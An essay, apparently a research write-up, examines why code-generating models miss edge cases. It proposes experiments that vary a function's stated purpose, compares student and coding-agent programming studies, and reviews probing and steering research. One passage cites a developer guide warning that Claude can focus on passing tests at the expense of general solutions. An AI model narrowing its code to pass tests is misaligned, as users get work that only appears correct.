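A failed test doesn't show why the model missed the required behaviour, even when a reader could have inferred it. A programmer who forgets about empty lists may know exactly what the code is for. "Understanding the purpose" is also a vague phrase, but an experiment can measure it if we define it as the extent to which a model's code changes in the right way when the purpose changes and everything else stays the same.

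### Three explanations for a missed edge case

Suppose a model writes a function that works on every ordinary input but mishandles an empty one. One explanation is that the model reproduced familiar code that fits the description, without understanding what the result would be used for. Ordinary inputs can't reveal this, because the familiar code handles them correctly. That code is most likely to differ from what the specification's author intended on edge cases, so a lack of understanding would show up there first.

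Shen and colleagues found that older models often described code by its misleading names, which fits this explanation. So does a longer-running doubt about whether text alone can teach meaning. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) explores this doubt through a thought experiment about whether a language model could learn a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, from raw code alone. That experiment concerns only what code does, however, and a model could learn precisely what a function does without learning why anyone wants it.

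Another explanation is that the model may be able to work out what the author wants, but its training and instructions give it no incentive to act on this. Yao and colleagues suggest that models skip untested behaviour because training doesn't reward it, or because coding tools ask for minimal changes. Anthropic's own guide for developers, *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lends this some support. It warns that Claude can focus too heavily on passing tests "at the expense of more general solutions". For users who find that Claude adds too much, it also offers a sample instruction not to write validation "for scenarios that can't happen". A model with that instruction might leave out a null check that it would otherwise have written. The guide gives no figures, so it establishes that the behaviour occurs but not how many missed edge cases it explains.

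The remaining explanation is that the specification and its purpose don't give enough information to settle the case. A model that then picks a different interpretation from the specification's author has guessed wrong rather than misunderstood. OpenAI reached a similar view about many SWE-bench failures, as did Yao and colleagues about some DeepSWE tasks.

This explanation applies even if a model always guesses the same way. Richter and Papadakis conclude from their results on repeated samples that "coherent model behavior cannot be interpreted as evidence of correct task understanding". By the same reasoning, a model that is consistently wrong hasn't necessarily misunderstood the task.

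Disagreement between models is slightly better evidence that the specification leaves a case open. When Yang and colleagues made the requirements of BigCodeBench tasks ambiguous, programs from different models conflicted 57.28% of the time. But some of those conflicts must come from ordinary mistakes, since one of the five models, CodeLlama, solved only about 6% of the tasks.

### Controls that separate the explanations

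Four controls could help to tell these explanations apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Control | Misunderstanding | Incentives | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule | The code follows it | The code follows it | The code follows it |
| Ask the model for a list of risky inputs | The list omits the case or gives a result that defeats the purpose | The list gives the case and the right result, but the code ignores it | The list may include the case, but the suggested result is a guess |
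| Give programmers the same specification | They agree on a result that the model misses | They agree on the result when asked, but may also leave it out if told to change little | They disagree, or agree on something the author didn't want |
| Change only the purpose | The code stays the same | The code stays the same until there is a reason to handle the case | The code changes whenever the new purpose settles the case |

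If a model handles an edge case correctly once the rule is stated, we can rule out that it was unable to write the code, though we still can't tell which of the three explanations is right. Liang and colleagues ran this control, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B often failed even with the rule stated. A model that weak may miss an unstated edge case because it can't write the code, whether or not it understands the purpose.

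Asking a model to list edge cases tests whether it can identify them at all. An early example comes from *GuardRails* (2023), a study of ambiguous purpose statements. The purpose statement for one of its functions, `first_nonzero()`, is unclear when the input list has either no non-zero numbers or only one non-zero value, NaN, which stands for an undefined number. When the researchers asked GitHub Copilot Chat for unit tests, it suggested examples of only one of these two kinds of input.

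The experiments by Haeri and Ghelichi come closer to testing a recent model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could name the risky inputs once it was prompted for rules about errors and boundaries, which is evidence against a simple lack of knowledge as the explanation. It also invented requirements that the author didn't have, as the missing-information explanation predicts.

The incentives explanation has less direct support. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged negative numbers in the range ticket and left them unhandled, but that is a single case, and the ticket's author may not have wanted them handled.

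A list of edge cases can also make a model seem to understand a function's purpose better than it does. Null, empty, negative, very large and non-English inputs are worth checking in almost any function, so a model could list them without considering what this function is for. The result the model proposes for each input, and the reason it gives, are more informative than the list itself. Researchers would also need to collect the list and the code in separate sessions, because listing the risks first may change the code the model writes.

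Incentives are especially hard to isolate with a prompt. Anthropic's guide suggests asking for a solution that works "for all valid inputs, not just the test cases". If a model handles an empty list only when given this instruction, the wording may have given it a reason to handle unusual inputs or just reminded it that they exist. Training two copies of a model with different rewards and giving both the same prompt would avoid that problem.

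### Changing the purpose of one function

The last control is the most direct test of the definition. Consider this specification, in an app where no two people can have the same user name:

```python
def short_name(username, limit):
    """Return a version of username at most limit characters long."""
```

One group of prompts adds the sentence "The app shows the result beside each message." Another group adds "The app looks up each user's saved settings by the result." The name, arguments, docstring and visible examples stay the same. The obvious code is `username[:limit]`, which keeps the first characters and drops the rest. With a limit of 8, it gives these results:

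| User name | Result | As a label beside a message | As a database key for settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ana" | "ana" | Correct | Correct |
| "marketing-uk" and "marketing-us" | "marketin" for both | Readable, though it doesn't distinguish them | Wrong, because two users would share one set of settings |
| "" (a guest with no user name) | "" | A blank label, which does little harm | Wrong, because all guests would share one set of settings |
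| "chez-zoë", with the two dots as a separate code point | "chez-zoe" | Wrong, because it shows a different name | Wrong, because the result may be another user's key |

A better key could combine the first few letters with a short code computed from the whole name, so that "marketing-uk" and "marketing-us" would almost certainly get different keys. Such a key would make a poor label, though. If a guest has no name, the function should probably raise an error when the result is used as a key, but a missing name shouldn't stop the app from showing a message.

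The hidden tests for labels would require readable text and no error for a guest. The tests for keys would require different results for the two marketing accounts and an error for a guest. No single program can pass both sets, so a model can't succeed through a lucky default. A model that always writes `username[:limit]` passes the label tests but fails the key tests, so it scores zero if a pair counts only when both programs pass.

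The row for "chez-zoë" would be a good test of Unicode handling, but it isn't useful for this comparison. The obvious code is wrong for both purposes, and counting visible characters would improve both versions, so a model could get the row right by always handling text carefully, whatever the function was for.

A few more conditions would make the result easier to interpret:

- Some prompts should omit the sentence about purpose, to reveal the model's default.
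- Programmers should see the same prompts. If they disagree about guests, the sentence doesn't settle that case, and the tests should leave it out.
- Some prompts should contain misleading words. "The app prints the result in the key to a chart" uses the word "key" but calls for a readable label. A model that responds by adding a computed code has reacted to the word and missed the purpose.

If the code stays the same whatever the purpose, researchers could ask the model in a new session whether the two marketing accounts may share a result. A correct answer would make misunderstanding a less likely explanation, but wouldn't show why the model hadn't applied that answer in its code.

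The paired tests by Liang and colleagues came closest to this design, but their examples gave the model part of the answer. If the purpose changes instead, the model has to derive the answer. Zhu and colleagues varied the surrounding code, which again gave the agents something to copy. DevIntent removed rules but did not state a purpose from which a model could infer them.

### Programmers miss cases too

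An experiment from the 1980s allows an unusually direct comparison between people and models. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program independently. The program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system, checked radar points against 15 conditions, mostly geometric, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

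In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents in 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 preliminary tests.

| Result over one million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
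|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if programs failed independently | About 126 | About 115 |

The agents did better overall, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Knight and Leveson printed the full specification in their paper, so the models may have seen it in training, perhaps with solutions. The students could ask questions by email and debug until they passed the preliminary tests, whereas the table omits the agents' 21 failed attempts. The two studies also used different reference solutions and different random inputs.

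In both experiments, separate programs shared mistakes far more often than chance would predict. One task required the students to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one point between the other two is either 0° or 180°. More than one student checked for 0° and forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson blame an incomplete analysis of the cases rather than the specification.

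Many agents made a geometric mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. Their code computed the circle that passes through all three points. That is often the smallest circle containing them, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Other agents left out conditions on when a rule applies. Ron and colleagues class these omissions as errors in the code. They call the circle method an incorrect shortcut, but they also link the failures it caused to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

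These mistakes are weak evidence that a model misunderstands the purpose of the code. A student who forgot the 180° case could still know what an anti-missile system is for. They probably didn't think of the case, or didn't know enough geometry to recognise it. A model may miss an edge case for similar reasons, which none of the three explanations covers.

The two studies also show that blame for a failure can fall on the programmer or the specification, depending on who judges it. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes gave different answers because the programs compared numbers with limited precision. Knight and Leveson attribute this to the programmers' "fundamental lack of understanding of numerical analysis". Some of the agents' programs, written with Gemini 3.1 Pro, made nearly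 the same mistake by measuring an angle in a way that was equivalent only in exact arithmetic. Ron and colleagues call this an ambiguity in the specification.

Because the specification was so detailed, neither experiment measures how well people infer unstated behaviour. *Probing the Unknown* (Denny, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested much vaguer specifications on about 1,000 first-year engineering students at the University of Auckland. One task was to "find the first vowel in a string". Students could enter any string and see the expected output before writing their code.

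Most people would not guess the expected outputs. For "pear" the output was "a", because "first" meant first in the order of the vowels, not first in the word. For "APPLE" it was a lower-case "a", and for a string without vowels it was a hyphen. Across three such tasks, students succeeded the first time without trying any inputs in fewer than 2% of attempts. Denny and colleagues find it implausible that even those successes were honest. If people almost never guess such rules, a model's failure to guess them can't be evidence that it understands purpose less well than people do.

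Students differed in how readily they looked for gaps. On each task, more than half of those who later failed the course tried no inputs before submitting code. Among those who earned an A, only 5.1% skipped this step on the first task and 2.4% on the last. Some students still overlooked obvious cases. One task asked for the smallest even value in a list, and a student admitted forgetting to check what should happen if the list had no even numbers.

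These studies lack a set of short, realistic tickets that both experienced programmers and current models have to interpret. Haing and colleagues and Yao and colleagues report no such comparison for their benchmarks, although Onagh and Nayebi showed that people working with ChatGPT could fill many gaps when a form prompted them. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) used a suitable design outside programming, giving hired participants exactly the same ambiguous inputs as the models. If programmers and code models were compared this way, agreement among the programmers would indicate which requirements a reader can infer, and a model that missed those requirements would fall short of a human standard.

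### Signals inside the models

Another approach is to look inside a model for signs that it represents what its code means. As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from those numbers.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on programs that move through a simple grid. The training text included example inputs and outputs but never the states in between. As training went on, a probe recovered those intermediate states from the model's activations with increasing accuracy. Because a probe can learn to compute an answer that the model never computed, Jin and Rinard added a comparison designed to separate what the model represents from what the probe has learned. Their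 results suggest that a model can track what a program does, at least in a very small programming language.

Nullability, or whether a value in a program can be null, is a signal closer to edge cases. *How Language Models Understand Nullability* (dmodel, 2025) tested whether models could complete 15 small programs in which correct code depends on where null values can go. The test covered models of different sizes and versions saved at different points in training. The models learned to handle null within a small part of a program before they could follow it from one part to another. This order matters because an unexpected null often comes from a function elsewhere in the code.

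The researchers then trained a probe to detect from the model's activations whether it treated a variable as nullable. They found that models develop an internal concept of nullability as model size and training time increase. This is good evidence against the idea that models handle null purely by matching surface text. But writing the function correctly also requires working out what it should do with a null value, and the probe doesn't measure that.

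A signal that a probe can read also doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes. A probe could probably detect whether a variable's name is long or short, but the length rarely affects the code the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes, a technique called steering. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) used it on models that predict the types of variables. In one example, renaming a variable from `config` to `__tmp0` made a model predict the wrong type. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between correct and incorrect cases, then added that average to the model's activations to steer it towards the right type.

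*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) looked for signals of correct and incorrect code in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, as it attempted MBPP problems. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, associated with words such as "None", flagged 98.5% of the incorrect programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were incorrect.

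An alarm that flagged every program would do about as well as this if 70% of the programs were wrong. Another of the study's measures suggests that this is roughly what happened. The feature ranked a random incorrect program above a random correct one only about 60% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time.

Steering with a different feature fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. When Tahimic and Cheng removed that feature's direction from the model, 83.6% of the correct programs broke, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. Many of the broken programs had turned into comments or empty text, so the feature may be necessary for writing any code, correct or not.

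Even successful steering may not reveal how a model normally works. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, point out that strong steering can push a feature far beyond the values it takes on natural text. In another small Gemma model, they studied a feature that responds to names unfamiliar to the model. Strong steering made the model decline to answer almost every question about such a name, but steering within the feature's natural range barely changed the model's behaviour.

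Their tests swap natural values between matched prompts, and the same method could work for null checks. Let c₁ be a prompt in which an argument can be null and c₀ a matching prompt in which it can't. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the values that the nullability feature takes on those prompts, and let Y(c, z) be how often the model writes a null check for prompt c when the feature has value z. The natural difference is Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀), and the two main measures are

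ρ_install = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

ρ_remove = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Suppose the model writes a null check for 80% of the prompts with a nullable argument and 20% of the others, so Δ is 60 points. If copying in the feature's "nullable" value raises the 20% to 29%, ρ_install is 9/60, or 0.15. If copying in the other value lowers the 80% to 50%, ρ_remove is 30/60, or 0.5. The feature would produce few null checks by itself, but the model would depend on it for many of those it normally writes.

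A low score wouldn't prove that the feature does nothing, because removing it may have no effect if other parts of the model carry the same information. Che and Li therefore also disturb an earlier part of the model, restore the feature's natural value later on, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. Their tests can also give positive results. In a very small model, Pythia-70M, a set of 147 features strongly affected whether the model chose "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence.

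Neither dmodel nor Tahimic and Cheng nor Che and Li looked for a signal of what a program is for. The `short_name` prompts could be used to look for one, because they differ only in purpose. Researchers could train a probe to tell the label prompts from the key prompts, then swap the values it reads and see whether the code changes to suit the other purpose.

### When a correct check is only a habit

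Successes need the same scrutiny as failures, because a model may handle an edge case correctly for incidental reasons. In DevIntent, the models listed prime factors in ascending order because the usual method happens to produce them that way. Similarly, a model could write a null check because such checks often appear at the start of similar functions, although the nullability researchers argue that models must understand when a value can be null in order "to write code that deals with nullable values".

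Anthropic's guide says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer. It recommends, among other things, telling them to validate only at system boundaries, such as input from users or other programs. This advice suggests that the models sometimes add checks that the code's purpose doesn't call for.

The `short_name` function shows why the presence of a check proves so little. Suppose a model begins both versions with these lines:

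```python
if not username:
    return ""
```

The model's check for a null user name prevents a crash, which is probably the right result when the function produces a label. When the function looks up settings, the same check gives every guest the same key, so one guest could change another's settings. A benchmark that tested only the label function would count the check as correct handling of null, even though the model would have written it whatever the function was for.

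Researchers could test whether a model adds null checks out of habit by making null impossible. In Kotlin, they could change the argument's type from `String?` to `String` and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. A model acting out of habit would tend to keep the check. If the model drops it, the check depended on whether null was possible. Testing whether the model chose the right result for null would still require changing the function's purpose.
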